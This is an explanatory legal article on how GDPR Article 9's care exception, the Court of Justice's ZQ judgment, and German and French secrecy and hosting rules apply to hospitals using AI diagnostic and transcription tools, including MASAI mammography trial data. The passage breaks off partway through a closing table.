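# GDPR Article 9 and the medical-diagnosis exception: AI that processes health and biometric data

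## What Article 9 forbids and what it allows for medical care

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's general law on personal data. The EU adopted it in 2016, and it has applied in every member state since 25 May 2018. Article 9 prohibits processing the kinds of data whose misuse can hurt people most, including health data, unless one of ten listed exceptions applies. Article 9(2)(h) is the exception for medicine, and the first to consider when a hospital uses artificial intelligence (AI) in diagnosis.

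Suppose a hospital runs an AI tool on a patient's chest scan. The software marks a suspicious spot and returns a probability of cancer, which a radiologist reads beside the image. Article 9's prohibition applies even if the image never leaves the hospital's systems, because the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines processing as any operation on personal data, including storage, retrieval, consultation and use. Software that reads a scan is therefore processing personal data, even if no person ever looks at the result.

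### Whose data, and who answers for them

The scan is personal data because the hospital can link it to an identifiable patient. This remains true if the hospital deletes the name but keeps a key that links the image to the patient's record. Under the GDPR, such data is pseudonymised, and recital 26 treats it as information about an identifiable person. (The recitals are numbered explanations that precede the articles. They guide interpretation but are not binding.) Only anonymous information, from which nobody could reasonably identify the patient, falls outside the GDPR.

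Article 4(15) defines "data concerning health" as personal data related to someone's physical or mental health that reveal something about their health status. Under recital 35 the category is broad. Whatever the source, it includes past, current and future health, disease risk, anything learned from examining a part of the body, and even a number that a health service assigns to a patient. The scan qualifies, and so does the cancer probability that the tool returns. The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the national data protection regulators until 2018, had gone further in its *Working Document on the processing of personal data relating to health* (2007). It considered everything in a medical file sensitive, even the date of admission, reasoning that staff would not have recorded it if it had no bearing on treatment.

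Article 4(14) defines biometric data more narrowly, as data that result from specific technical processing of bodily or behavioural traits and that allow or confirm a person's unique identification, such as facial images and fingerprints. Article 9(1) prohibits processing them only where the purpose is to identify someone uniquely. A clinic does this when it matches a patient's fingerprint to a record, but software that measures a tumour does not. Lawyers dispute whether this part of the prohibition covers some medical images, especially photographs of faces. The dispute matters little for the chest scan, because the image is health data either way.

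The controller, meaning whoever decides the purposes and means of the processing, must identify an exception that applies. Here the controller is the hospital. A company that hosts the software and acts only on the hospital's instructions is a processor, and the hospital still has to justify what the company does on its behalf. The roles depend on who actually decides, so a supplier that keeps the scans to improve its own product becomes a controller for that use and needs its own exception.

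### The prohibition and its exceptions

Article 9, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, has four paragraphs. Paragraph 1 prohibits processing health data, genetic data, biometric data used for identification, data about sex life or sexual orientation, and data that reveal ethnic origin, politics, religion or trade union membership. Paragraph 2 lists the exceptions, lettered (a) to (j). Paragraph 3 adds a condition of professional secrecy to point (h), and lawyers often treat the two as a single rule, the care exception. Paragraph 4 lets member states add their own conditions for genetic, biometric and health data.

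An exception lifts only the prohibition in Article 9. The rest of the GDPR still applies, including the need for one of the six legal bases in Article 6(1), such as a task in the public interest.

The care exception has a predecessor in Article 8 of the European Union's Data Protection Directive, *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995). Article 8 required member states to prohibit the processing of health data, but lifted the prohibition for preventive medicine, diagnosis, care or treatment, and the management of health services, provided that the person processing the data was a health professional under a duty of secrecy or someone with an equivalent duty. Member states implemented the directive through their own statutes, which diverged. In the UK, *Conditions relevant for purposes of the first principle* (2007), a schedule to the 1998 data protection statute, counted medical research among "medical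 purposes", whereas the Article 29 Working Party read the directive's exception as excluding research.

The GDPR is a regulation, so it binds hospitals and companies directly. It added genetic and biometric data to the protected categories and extended the care exception to occupational medicine, assessments of working capacity and social care. It also created separate exceptions for public health and scientific research, which the directive had largely left to national legislators acting in the "substantial public interest".

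The wording may change again. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that member states had agreed a position on amending the GDPR. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) that this is only the Council's opening position in negotiations with the European Parliament and the Commission, so the 2016 text remains the law.

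### The care exception, phrase by phrase

Point (h) begins with a closed list of purposes: preventive or occupational medicine, the assessment of an employee's working capacity, medical diagnosis, the provision of health or social care or treatment, and the management of health or social care systems and services. A tool that looks for cancer on a scan clearly serves diagnosis, but it is harder to say what counts as "management". In 2007, under the directive, the Article 29 Working Party accepted invoicing, accounting and statistics, but excluded reimbursement by a sickness insurer and the pursuit of money claims. The GDPR refers to the management of systems as well as services, and recital 52 names the efficient settling of insurance claims as a reason for which legislators may lift the prohibition. Software that schedules beds or audits claims may therefore fit the exception better than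 it did in 2007, though how much better is open to argument.

The processing must also be "necessary" for the purpose. The directive used the word "required" instead, and the Working Party took this to mean more than useful, so anyone who enters an item of data into an electronic health record must be able to justify that item. Applied to an AI tool, this approach would mean justifying each input. A lung-cancer detector needs the chest image and probably earlier images for comparison, but it is hard to see why it would need the patient's psychiatric history.

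It is harder to say whether the hospital needs the tool at all. Recital 39 would allow processing only where the controller could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means, and a radiologist can read a scan unaided. Read that strictly, the test would also rule out the digital archive that holds the scan, which nobody proposes. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) of AI models, from the Working Party's successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), sets out a more workable test. Under it, necessity depends on whether the processing will achieve the aim and whether a less intrusive way of achieving it exists. The opinion applies this test to the "legitimate interests" basis in Article 6, but it suits a diagnostic tool well enough. It would also make evidence of accuracy a legal matter, since a tool that does not improve diagnosis can hardly be necessary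 for it.

Next, the processing must rest either on EU or national law or on a "contract with a health professional". The law is usually national health legislation. Under Recital 41, it need not be an act of parliament, but it must be clear and precise, and people must be able to foresee how it will apply to them. The obvious example of the contract is the agreement under which a doctor treats a patient. Article 9 does not specify who the other party must be, but one party must be a health professional. A software company ordinarily is not one, so an app's terms of service are a poor substitute for a treatment contract.

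The last element is secrecy. Article 9(3) allows processing for these purposes "by or under the responsibility of" a professional who owes a duty of professional secrecy, or by another person who owes such a duty. The directive required a professional, or someone under an equivalent duty, to process the data, and did not mention responsibility. The newer wording fits software better because a program, which cannot owe a duty of secrecy, can process a scan under the responsibility of a radiologist who does.

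The duty of secrecy has to come from Union or national law, or from rules made by a competent national body. A confidentiality clause in a supply contract is not enough by itself. The Article 29 Working Party wanted such rules to carry effective sanctions, and wanted non-medical staff to be obliged to use the data only for the listed purposes. It also doubted that secrecy alone was enough once records moved online. Medical confidentiality developed between one patient and one doctor, but a shared electronic record gives access to professionals who never treated the patient. The Working Party therefore proposed limiting access to those currently involved in the patient's treatment. The same concern is stronger for an AI tool that a supplier's engineers can access from outside.

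A hospital cannot tell from these rules in advance whether a given tool qualifies. Pierce (2018), in *Machine Learning for Diagnosis and Treatment*, observed that how much the exception allows depends largely on how a program is configured, applied and integrated into care. The same software could qualify on one ward but not on another, because the second ward feeds it more data or sends the results somewhere else.

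### The exceptions that compete with it

A hospital or company that cannot use the care exception has four realistic alternatives.

- **Explicit consent, point (a).** The patient may lift the prohibition for specified purposes, unless national law rules this out. The Article 29 Working Party regarded consent under threat of worse treatment as no consent at all, and thought it misleading for a doctor to ask for consent to processing that the care itself makes unavoidable.
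- **Substantial public interest, point (g).** A Union or national law must authorise the processing, stay proportionate to its aim and contain specific safeguards. The Working Party thought that the directive's counterpart could support a national system of electronic records.
- **Public health, point (i).** This covers such things as cross-border epidemics and the quality and safety of care, medicines and medical devices. It too depends on a law with safeguards, professional secrecy in particular.
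- **Scientific research, point (j).** The processing must rest on a Union or national law and respect the safeguards in Article 89(1), for instance pseudonymisation.

Only consent is available without legislation. A hospital cannot declare its own project to be in the substantial public interest, and it cannot rely on point (j) if parliament has not passed a suitable research law. In *Assessment of the EU Member States' rules on health data*, a 2021 study for the European Commission, the Dutch health research institute Nivel and its partners concluded that consent becomes the default for reusing health data wherever specific national legislation is missing. But asking very large numbers of past patients for explicit consent to a new purpose would take disproportionate effort, as Meszaros, Minari and Huys pointed out in *The future regulation of artificial intelligence systems in healthcare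 services* (2022).

### What member states may add

Article 9(4) lets member states impose "further conditions, including limitations" on the processing of genetic, biometric and health data, the kinds of data medical AI is most likely to use. A hospital that meets every condition of the care exception may therefore still breach its own country's law.

Nivel and its partners found that some countries had permissive rules, while others had rules so strict that they hindered the exchange of information between health professionals. Several governments were reconsidering their first attempts at adapting to the GDPR. The rules differ even for ordinary treatment. According to slides by a co-author of the study, which EUPHA, the European Public Health Association, has put online, some member states base the sharing of data for care on consent, others on the provision of care itself, and others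 on the public interest. A supplier that sells one diagnostic tool in several countries must therefore repeat its legal analysis for each. The GDPR was meant to end the fragmentation that recital 9 attributes to the earlier directive, but for health data it has only partly done so.

### Building a tool and using it

Developers usually build a diagnostic AI tool by training it on thousands of scans from earlier patients, together with the doctors' diagnoses, and adjusting it until its answers come close to the doctors'. This training also involves processing health data, and the care exception does not automatically cover it.

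Developing a diagnostic AI tool and using it each require their own Article 9 exception and legal basis because of purpose limitation. Article 5(1)(b) requires controllers to collect data for specified purposes and bars further processing that is incompatible with them, and each exception in Article 9(2) is also tied to a purpose. Using the tool helps diagnose the patient being scanned, while training it does not benefit the patients whose scans were used, who were diagnosed years ago. The controllers often differ as well, since a company decides how to develop the product and a hospital decides whether to use it.

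Point (h) refers to "medical diagnosis" without specifying whose, so a developer could argue that training on old scans is necessary for diagnosing future patients. The Article 29 Working Party rejected that reading under the earlier directive, limiting the exception to processing needed to provide care directly and excluding medical research. The structure of the GDPR supports the same conclusion, because point (j), the research exception, would add little for medicine if the care exception already covered developing new diagnostic methods.

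Developers can also rely on Article 5(1)(b), under which further processing for scientific research does not count as incompatible with the original purpose if the Article 89(1) safeguards are in place. This helps with purpose limitation, but it does not lift the prohibition in Article 9(1), so the developer still needs an exception. It is also uncertain what qualifies as research. Meszaros and colleagues noted that the GDPR's broad description, which includes privately funded research and technological development, appears only in a recital, so member states can define the term differently.

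The EDPB says regulators should assess case by case whether the development and deployment of an AI model involve separate purposes. It uses "development" to cover every stage before deployment, according to the law firm CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*. But the opinion does not settle the question for medicine, because it leaves out both special categories of data and the compatibility of purposes, as gdpr.blog.hu's *Development and deployment of AI models in a GDPR compliant way* (2024) points out. With a diagnostic tool, the facts usually suggest separate purposes, because the people whose data are used to develop it are different from the people who benefit.

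In some tools, the phases overlap by design. Pierce described memory-based learning, in which the software compares a new patient with stored groups of earlier patients and then adds the new patient's data to those groups. Because the comparison serves that patient's treatment but the addition serves later patients, a hospital that relies on the care exception for the comparison still needs a ground for keeping the data in those groups.

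A hospital that buys a tool must also consider how the supplier built it. If the model still contains personal data from its training, the EDPB wants regulators to consider whether the hospital made an appropriate check that the developer had not processed those data unlawfully. The check should cover where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found an infringement, and it should go deeper when the deployment carries greater risks. If the developer can show that the model is anonymous and that running it involves no personal data from the training, the earlier illegality should not affect the hospital's use, and the hospital then has to justify processing only the patient's own scan.

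## The ZQ judgment: the conditions the Court of Justice set for using health data in medicine

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, ruled on the care exception in a dispute between a German IT administrator and his employer. The Court had to decide who may rely on the exception, whether unwritten conditions limit it, and whether it is enough on its own to make the processing lawful. The case did not involve AI, but a hospital that wants to use AI in diagnosis faces the same questions.

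### An employee's medical report in his employer's archive

The administrator, whom the Court calls ZQ, worked for the Medizinischer Dienst der Krankenversicherung Nordrhein (MDK), a public body that gives medical opinions to statutory health insurers in the North Rhine region. When an insurer doubts that a member is too ill to work, the MDK assesses the case. According to the Landesarbeitsgericht Düsseldorf (2020), the labour court that heard ZQ's appeal, the MDK had 1,049 employees and wrote 663,467 opinions in 2018, so it was bound to receive requests about its own staff.

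Under the MDK's rules, a special unit handled such requests in a protected area of the IT system, away from the employee's own workplace, and a different medical service carried out any necessary medical examination. Thirty-six people had access to the protected area, including ZQ and eight other IT employees.

ZQ went on sick leave in November 2017. In June 2018 his insurer, which was paying him sickness benefit, asked the MDK for an opinion. A doctor in the special unit called ZQ's doctor and wrote a report that included the diagnosis. ZQ's doctor told him about the call. On 1 August ZQ called a colleague in the IT department, who found the report in the archive, photographed it and sent him the pictures. Two weeks later he demanded €20,000 in damages.

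ZQ argued that the MDK, as his employer, should not have obtained his diagnosis by acting as a medical service. He said that another service should have written the report, and that any questions to his doctor should have been put in writing because a telephone call leaves room to find out more. He also thought that too many colleagues could open the file. The MDK replied that it had acted for the insurer. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), it also argued that ZQ had caused the damage himself by sending a colleague into the archive.

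ZQ had reason to worry about mixing the two roles. In December 2019, while his appeal was pending, the MDK twice dismissed him without notice, saying that his claims in the lawsuit had shaken its trust in him. He challenged both dismissals. The court found, however, that nobody involved in personnel decisions had been able to open the report. According to the access log, only people working on the case and the colleague ZQ had asked had opened it.

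Two labour courts rejected the claim. In August 2021 the Bundesarbeitsgericht, Germany's Federal Labour Court, referred five questions to the Court of Justice. The first was whether the care exception bars a medical service from processing its own employee's health data.

### The Court's five answers

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered on 21 December 2023, in Case C-667/21. The EU's Official Journal published the answers in February 2024, with the Polish edition titled *Wyrok Trybunału (trzecia izba) z dnia 21 grudnia 2023 r* (2024).

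The Court held that a medical service may rely on the care exception to assess the working capacity of its own employee, provided that it processes the data as a medical service and not as an employer, and that it meets the conditions expressly stated in Article 9(2)(h) and Article 9(3). The Court did not require the neutral third party that ZQ had wanted. According to García Vidal (2024), in *El tratamiento de datos personales de carácter médico*, this was because neither the wording of point (h) nor its drafting history contains such a condition, and because recital 52 expressly covers processing to settle health insurance claims.

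The Court said in the same judgment that the exceptions in Article 9(2) form an exhaustive list and that courts must read them restrictively. The result still favoured the controller because the Court read the listed conditions strictly and did not add others.

On ZQ's next point, the Court held that Article 9(3) does not oblige a controller to ensure that none of the patient's colleagues can see the data. National law adopted under Article 9(4) can still impose such a duty, as can the GDPR's principles of integrity and confidentiality in Article 5(1)(f), which Article 32 spells out in measures such as encryption. Colleagues' access is therefore a matter of security, and what protection is adequate depends on the risk. In a non-binding opinion of May 2023, Advocate General Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona thought that the MDK needed stronger protection than usual against access by ZQ's colleagues.

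The Court's third answer, which has the widest reach, is that processing under the care exception is lawful only if it also meets at least one of the conditions in Article 6(1). The Court reasoned that Article 6(1) exhaustively lists the cases in which any processing is lawful. Taylor Wessing reported that the Advocate General had instead distinguished between Article 9 exceptions that already contain a legal basis and those that need a separate one. The Court ruled only on point (h), but according to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss data protection site, the Court's reasoning can only mean that every exception in Article 9(2) also needs an Article 6 basis.

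The last two answers concern compensation under Article 82. Damages compensate a person for harm actually suffered and do not punish the controller. The controller is liable only if it was at fault, but the Court presumes fault, so the controller must prove that it was not at fault. The degree of fault does not affect the amount owed for non-material harm such as distress. The Advocate General had proposed liability without fault. A hospital that lets health data leak is therefore somewhat safer than under that proposal, but only if it has kept records, such as access logs, to defend itself.

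### How the case ended in Germany

The Federal Labour Court dismissed ZQ's claim on 20 June 2024. According to the lawyer Fingerle in *Protection of employee data, processing of health data in the employment relationship*, the court found no breach of the GDPR, so it did not need to decide whether ZQ had suffered harm.

The court treated the processing, including the doctor's telephone call, as necessary for a report that the insurer had commissioned under German law. Article 9(3) was satisfied because everyone with access owed either professional secrecy or "social secrecy", a German statutory duty that covers people who handle social insurance data and applies even between colleagues. German law contained no extra restriction under Article 9(4). The court also found the MDK's security measures adequate, and gave weight to the fact that the only proven unauthorised access had happened on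 ZQ's own initiative.

Fingerle draws the general lesson that an employer may process health data where a legal mandate covers it, and that a mandate in national law is enough. Hospitals should be careful about applying this to AI, because a statute gave the MDK the specific job of writing the kind of report at issue in ZQ, whereas national health law usually gives a hospital the job of treating patients and lets it choose its tools. The hospital then has to show that a tool is necessary.

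### An ordered test, applied to mammograms

The Court did not set out a sequence of steps, but its answers can be put into one. Imagine a hospital that invites women for breast screening. Its software gives every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) a risk score and marks suspicious areas, and radiologists decide whether to call the woman back. The hospital should ask:

1. Is it processing health data? It is: the image, the score and the marks all qualify.
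2. In what capacity is it acting, and for which purpose? Looking for cancer is preventive medicine and medical diagnosis, and the hospital is acting as a provider of care.
3. Is the processing necessary for that purpose? This applies to each item of data fed into the software and to the use of the software at all.
4. Does the processing rest on EU or national law, or on a contract with a health professional? For a public screening programme, the basis is normally national health law.
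5. Does someone who owes a legal duty of secrecy carry out the processing or take responsibility for it? The radiologist does. The hospital's IT administrators need a duty of their own if they can open the images, as the MDK's did, and whether an outside supplier's engineers have one depends on national law.
6. Has the member state added conditions under Article 9(4)?
7. Which legal basis in Article 6(1) applies?
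8. Does the processing respect the principles in Article 5 and the security duties in Article 32?

If the hospital fails at steps 2 to 5, it loses the care exception but may still qualify for another because, as García Vidal notes, the exceptions are independent. If it fails at step 7 or 8, no exception will help.

The capacity in which a hospital acts (step 2) matters most when a patient is also an employee. If the hospital screens one of its own nurses, its radiologists may read her mammogram with the software, as they would for any patient. If the personnel department looked up her score before renewing her contract, the hospital would be acting as an employer and could not rely on the judgment. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Data Protection Authority Statement on Processing Employee Health Data*, the Polish data protection authority also linked the exception to a body's work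 as a medical service in its 15 March 2024 statement on medical bodies that are also employers. The same reasoning suggests that a hospital which reuses the nurse's mammogram to improve a commercial product is no longer acting as her care provider.

The MDK's security measures are a fair model. Users signed in with personal software certificates, an encrypted key linked the medical findings to the insured person's details, and a log recorded who had opened what. A hospital can protect the software's output in the same way, and it should decide in advance whether radiographers, receptionists and administrators need to see the risk score or only the radiologist's conclusion.

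### The legal basis for a public hospital and a private clinic

A public hospital will normally rely on Article 6(1)(e), a task carried out in the public interest. When the Federal Labour Court referred ZQ's case, it considered two bases for the MDK, a legal obligation and a public-interest task, according to a summary in the journal Betriebs-Berater (2021). Like the MDK, a public hospital is a public body with statutory duties. The public-interest task suits its use of AI better, because a statute may require it to offer screening but will seldom require it to read the images with a particular kind of software. The law that creates the task need not mention AI, since under recital 45 a single law can support several processing operations. The hospital cannot rely on "legitimate interests" under Article 6(1)(f), which is not available to public authorities performing their tasks.

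A private clinic will usually rely on Article 6(1)(b), because it processes the patient's images to carry out the examination she has contracted for. If she has no contract with the clinic, perhaps because her employer arranged the appointment, the most likely alternative is legitimate interests, and the clinic must weigh its interests against hers. A private clinic that runs part of a public screening programme may be able to use Article 6(1)(e) if national law has entrusted the task to it.

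Article 6(1)(b) requires a contract to which the patient is a party, whereas Article 9(2)(h) requires a contract with a health professional. A patient's agreement with her own radiologist meets both requirements. If she signs with the company that owns the clinic instead, it is less clear that she has contracted with a health professional, and the clinic would do better to rely on the national law that regulates medical treatment to satisfy Article 9(2)(h).

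The legal basis affects whether a patient can object to the processing. Article 21 gives people a right to object when the basis is a public-interest task or legitimate interests, and the controller must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds to continue. The right does not apply when the basis is a contract. A woman in the public programme could therefore object to the software reading her mammogram, whereas a private patient would have to negotiate or go elsewhere. Neither institution needs the patient's consent as its basis.

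### Can AI be necessary when a doctor could decide alone?

The Court does not explain the word "necessary" in Article 9(2)(h) in any of its five answers, and a diagnostic AI tool is most open to challenge at step 3.

The Court's instruction to interpret the exceptions restrictively supports a strict reading of "necessary". On that reading, a patient's diagnosis does not depend on AI, because radiologists read mammograms for decades without it. A literal reading of Recital 39 also supports this view. If every tool that helped a little counted as necessary, the word would add nothing to the list of purposes in point (h). A strict reader would also put the burden of justification on the hospital, because a prohibition with exceptions is meant to make those relying on an exception justify doing so.

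ZQ's own case is evidence against reading "necessary" so strictly. He had named two alternatives that would have exposed less of his data to his employer: a report by another medical service, and a written enquiry instead of a telephone call. Both were possible, but the Federal Labour Court still found the MDK's processing necessary, including the call. It evidently did not take "necessary" to mean that the purpose could not be achieved in any other way. The ruling has limited weight for AI because it comes from one national court and concerns a report that a statute provided for, but it does apply point (h) itself.

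The Court of Justice said more about necessity in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a ruling on credit information agencies given two weeks before the ZQ judgment. Under its interpretation of Article 6(1)(f), processing is necessary if the controller cannot reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by means that intrude less on people's rights. The EDPB's test for AI models, published a year later, is similar. If the Court's test applied to medicine, using AI could be necessary even though a radiologist can diagnose without it. That would depend on whether the radiologist diagnoses as well without AI and whether working without it is really less intrusive.

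The evidence on the first point is unusually good for breast screening. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups and left 19 of them out of the analysis, as HealthDay (2026) reported. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious findings for them, according to Lund University. A radiologist looked at every mammogram in both groups, so the trial did not test software that reports on its own. Such software would also run into the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions.

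*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results and was published in *The Lancet* on 31 January 2026. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last. These include cancers that screening missed.

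| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Sensitivity (share of all cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The groups were almost equal in size, so AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers, without more false alarms. Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings, which the trial's earlier analyses had already reported, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

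The result for interval cancers is weaker than the headlines suggest. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so chance could account for the difference. The investigators designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse, and it did. A strict reader can fairly say that this is a poor argument for the necessity of AI, because a hospital can use two radiologists if they protect women equally well. Some of the additional cancers found at screening might also never have harmed the woman, and the trial's two years of follow-up is too short to show how many.

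Still, the difference in sensitivity is statistically significant, and it bears directly on diagnosis, the purpose that point (h) names. Screening by two radiologists without AI did not find about a quarter of the cancers known by the end of the follow-up, compared with about a fifth for screening with AI. A hospital does not have to prove that a method saves lives to call it part of diagnosis. Under the test from the credit agency case, two radiologists without AI are not "just as effective" at finding cancer.

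Having a second radiologist read the mammograms instead of the software may not be much less intrusive, because the radiologist also has to open the woman's images. The software adds little intrusion if it runs inside the hospital, uses only mammograms and produces a score that only the screening unit can see. It adds more if the supplier receives the images or if the software draws on the rest of her medical record.

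The time AI saves radiologists supports a separate argument under point (h), which also covers the management of health care services. Lund University notes that breast radiologists are in short supply, and ecancer reports that the investigators thought their findings could justify introducing AI, particularly where staff are scarce. A screening service that cannot find a second reader for each mammogram does not really have double reading as an alternative. But almost any software saves someone time, so a hospital could describe any saving as management. The argument is most convincing where the shortage is documented and where, as in MASAI, saving time did not reduce accuracy. A hospital that only wanted to cut its wage bill would have a harder case.

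The hospital has to judge necessity for the whole group it invites to screening, because nobody knows in advance which women have cancer. One could further object that it was unnecessary to process the data of women without breast cancer with the software, since they made up well over 99% of the women in the trial and the software altered nothing for most of them. But the same objection would apply to the radiologist's own reading, or to screening altogether.

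On balance, the comparative reading is better. It still requires a hospital to produce evidence that the software improves diagnosis, or maintains it where staff are short, but it does not make the lawfulness of a medical technique depend on whether doctors once managed without it. The evidence must also match the software and the way the hospital uses it. MASAI supports using the kind of software it tested in a programme where two radiologists would otherwise read each image. It offers little support to a hospital that uses another product on younger women with symptoms. That hospital can collect its own evidence first, but its purpose while doing so is at least partly research, and for that part it will need the research exception or the women's explicit consent.

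## AI from outside suppliers: professional secrecy in Germany and the Cegedim Santé fine in France

Professional secrecy caused little trouble in ZQ's case, because everyone who could open his report worked for the MDK and owed a duty of secrecy under German law. Hospitals' AI software, by contrast, often runs on the supplier's servers or on cloud servers that the supplier rents, and engineers who have taken no medical oath may open patient files to trace a fault. Whether the care exception covers outsourced processing therefore depends on what Article 9(3) means by processing "under the responsibility of" a professional.

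### Is a processor contract enough?

Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a controller must have a contract with any processor that handles its data. The processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions, must keep the data secure, needs authorisation to bring in subcontractors, and must delete or return the data when the service ends. Some would say that this satisfies Article 9(3) because the supplier makes no decisions of its own and the doctor answers for the use of the software, so the supplier's servers process the scan under the doctor's responsibility.

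On a stricter reading of Article 9(3), the supplier's staff must themselves be under a legal duty of secrecy. A promise of confidentiality is enough under Article 28(3)(b), but it falls short of that duty. If a processor contract always satisfied Article 9(3), a hospital could replace a legal duty with a contractual one just by outsourcing the work. The Court of Justice's instruction to read the exceptions restrictively also supports the stricter reading.

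The wording suggests that a contract can bring a supplier within the exception. Article 9(3) separately covers people who owe secrecy themselves, so the phrase "under the responsibility of" would be redundant unless it also covered some people who do not. But the responsible person must be a professional, and the controller is not always one. A family doctor who runs a practice alone is both. In a hospital, the controller is the institution, the purchasing department signs the contract, and the radiologists may never see it. The contract can then support the exception only if a professional, such as the head of radiology, has a real say in what data the supplier may open and why.

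The Court did not have to settle this in ZQ. A hospital can avoid the dispute if national law also binds the supplier's people to secrecy, as German law does.

### Germany: helpers who can go to prison

Section 203 of the German Criminal Code makes it an offence for doctors, pharmacists, psychologists and some other professionals to disclose a secret learned in their work. Doctors could safely share secrets with their practice's own assistants, but until 2017 it was unclear whether an outside IT company counted as an assistant. A doctor who let such a company maintain the patient records therefore risked prosecution unless the patients had agreed.

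Parliament changed this in 2017. In the explanatory notes to the bill, which the Bundestag published, the drafters accepted that bringing in outsiders weakens the protection of secrets, and they made the outsiders criminally liable to compensate. In the official English translation that juris hosts, section 203 now works as follows:

- A doctor may reveal secrets to outside people involved in the doctor's work, as far as this is necessary to use their service. Those people may in turn involve subcontractors on the same terms.
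- An outside helper who reveals a secret without authority faces up to one year in prison or a fine, the same penalty as the doctor. The maximum is two years if the helper did it for payment, for gain or to cause harm.
- The doctor also commits an offence if a helper reveals a secret and the doctor had not taken care that the helper was formally bound to secrecy. A supplier that uses a cloud company has the same responsibility for the cloud company.

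The necessity requirement covers less here than in the care exception. The disclosure must be necessary for using the service, but the doctor does not have to prove that the practice needed the service. The requirement still limits disclosure in practice. An engineer repairing the part of a program that displays scans may need one scan that triggers the fault, but will hardly ever need the whole archive.

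A supplier's engineer who opens a German patient's scan has a statutory duty of secrecy, so the hospital satisfies even the stricter reading of Article 9(3). The hospital still needs an Article 28 contract with the supplier, because section 203 only determines whether a disclosure is a crime.

In practice, the threat of prison is limited. Under section 205, prosecutors pursue these offences only if someone requests it, and a patient rarely learns that an engineer on another continent has read the file. German authorities would also struggle to prosecute that engineer.

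### Rules for the servers

Germany and France therefore regulate the hosting as well. Germany does so in section 393 of Book V of the Social Code, the statute on public health insurance. The section's current version has been in force since 1 July 2024. Deloitte Legal's *Use of cloud services in the healthcare sector* explains that a cloud supplier may handle the data only as a processor and, broadly, only in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and countries whose data protection the European Commission has recognised as adequate.

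BVMed's *C5-Testat / § 393 SGB V Cloud-Einsatz im Gesundheitswesen* (2026), an information sheet from the German medical technology association, adds that the company processing the data needs an establishment in Germany and the service needs a C5 Type 2 attestation. C5 is a catalogue of security criteria from Germany's federal cybersecurity office, and Type 2 means that an auditor checked whether the controls worked over a period of time.

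Section 393 covers only the statutory insurance system, which serves about 90% of the population according to Inside Privacy's *Germany enacts stricter requirements for the processing of health data*. BVMed notes that it does not apply to treatment billed to a private insurer or paid for directly by the patient. A clinic can therefore be subject to section 393 for some patients but not others. Few clinics will want to run two systems, so most will presumably apply the stricter rule to everyone.

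Suppliers object to the rule. A 2026 lobbying submission, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2606300038*, called it unclear and inconsistent with the GDPR and proposed new wording. The association BVMed complained in its *Stellungnahme Gesetz für Daten und digitale Innovation im Gesundheitswesen (GeDIG)* that the government's new digital health bill leaves section 393 in place, so companies that sell across Europe must keep paying for national certificates that other countries do not recognise.

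In France, a company that hosts health data for a hospital or doctor must be certified as a health-data host (*hébergeur de données de santé*) if the data were collected during prevention, diagnosis or care. It must store the data within the EEA and disclose its subcontractors and where they are established.

Both certificates cover the security and location of the servers, so a supplier can pass either audit and still use the data for a purpose unrelated to care.

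### A tool that listens to the consultation

All these rules apply to software that writes up consultations. A microphone in the surgery records the doctor and the patient. The recording goes to the supplier's servers, where one model turns the speech into text and a second condenses it into a draft note with the usual headings, such as symptoms, findings and plan. The doctor corrects the draft and saves it in the patient's record.

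Keeping a record is part of providing care, so the purpose fits the care exception. Necessity is harder to show under the comparative test from the credit agency case, because the doctor could type the note instead, which intrudes less. A recording also captures remarks that a doctor might leave out of a typed note as irrelevant, such as those about a brother's drinking or a colleague's pregnancy. Doctors who type while they listen may miss things or write thin notes, but a practice that relies on this argument should have some evidence that the tool does better. The practice can also make the recording less intrusive by deleting it as soon as the doctor has approved the note.

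France has the most specific guidance. *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins* (Renner, Valois and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a hospital or doctor should check before using AI in care, and names drafting assistants among the systems it covers. Renner, Valois and colleagues work for the Haute Autorité de santé, France's health authority, and the CNIL, the French supervisory authority. The text is a working document dated 16 February 2026. It was open for consultation from 5 March to 16 April, according to *Guide HAS/CNIL* (2026), a notice from the Paris public hospital group AP-HP.

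Renner and colleagues explain that the doctor or hospital that decides to use such a tool is the controller and remains fully responsible for the medical act. If the supplier is a processor, the contract should contain a specific confidentiality clause for the supplier and its authorised staff, suited to data under professional secrecy. The contract should also list which data the service needs and which it does not. For example, a tool may not need the patient's identity or national health number. Renner and colleagues also want the supplier to describe the whole route of the data, including any outside services the software uses, since many products now send text to another company's model. They advise doctors not to sign if that route is unclear.

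The supplier may reuse the data for its own purposes only with the controller's prior written agreement, and Renner and colleagues recommend that the contract list all the permitted purposes. They treat each reuse, such as training a model or having people label recordings, as separate processing that must itself be lawful. The doctor must therefore agree in writing, but that agreement cannot replace a missing Article 9 exception. The table shows how these rules apply to a transcription tool.

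| What happens to the recording | Who decides on it | Does the care exception cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software turns it into a draft note | The doctor | Yes, if the tool is necessary for the record |
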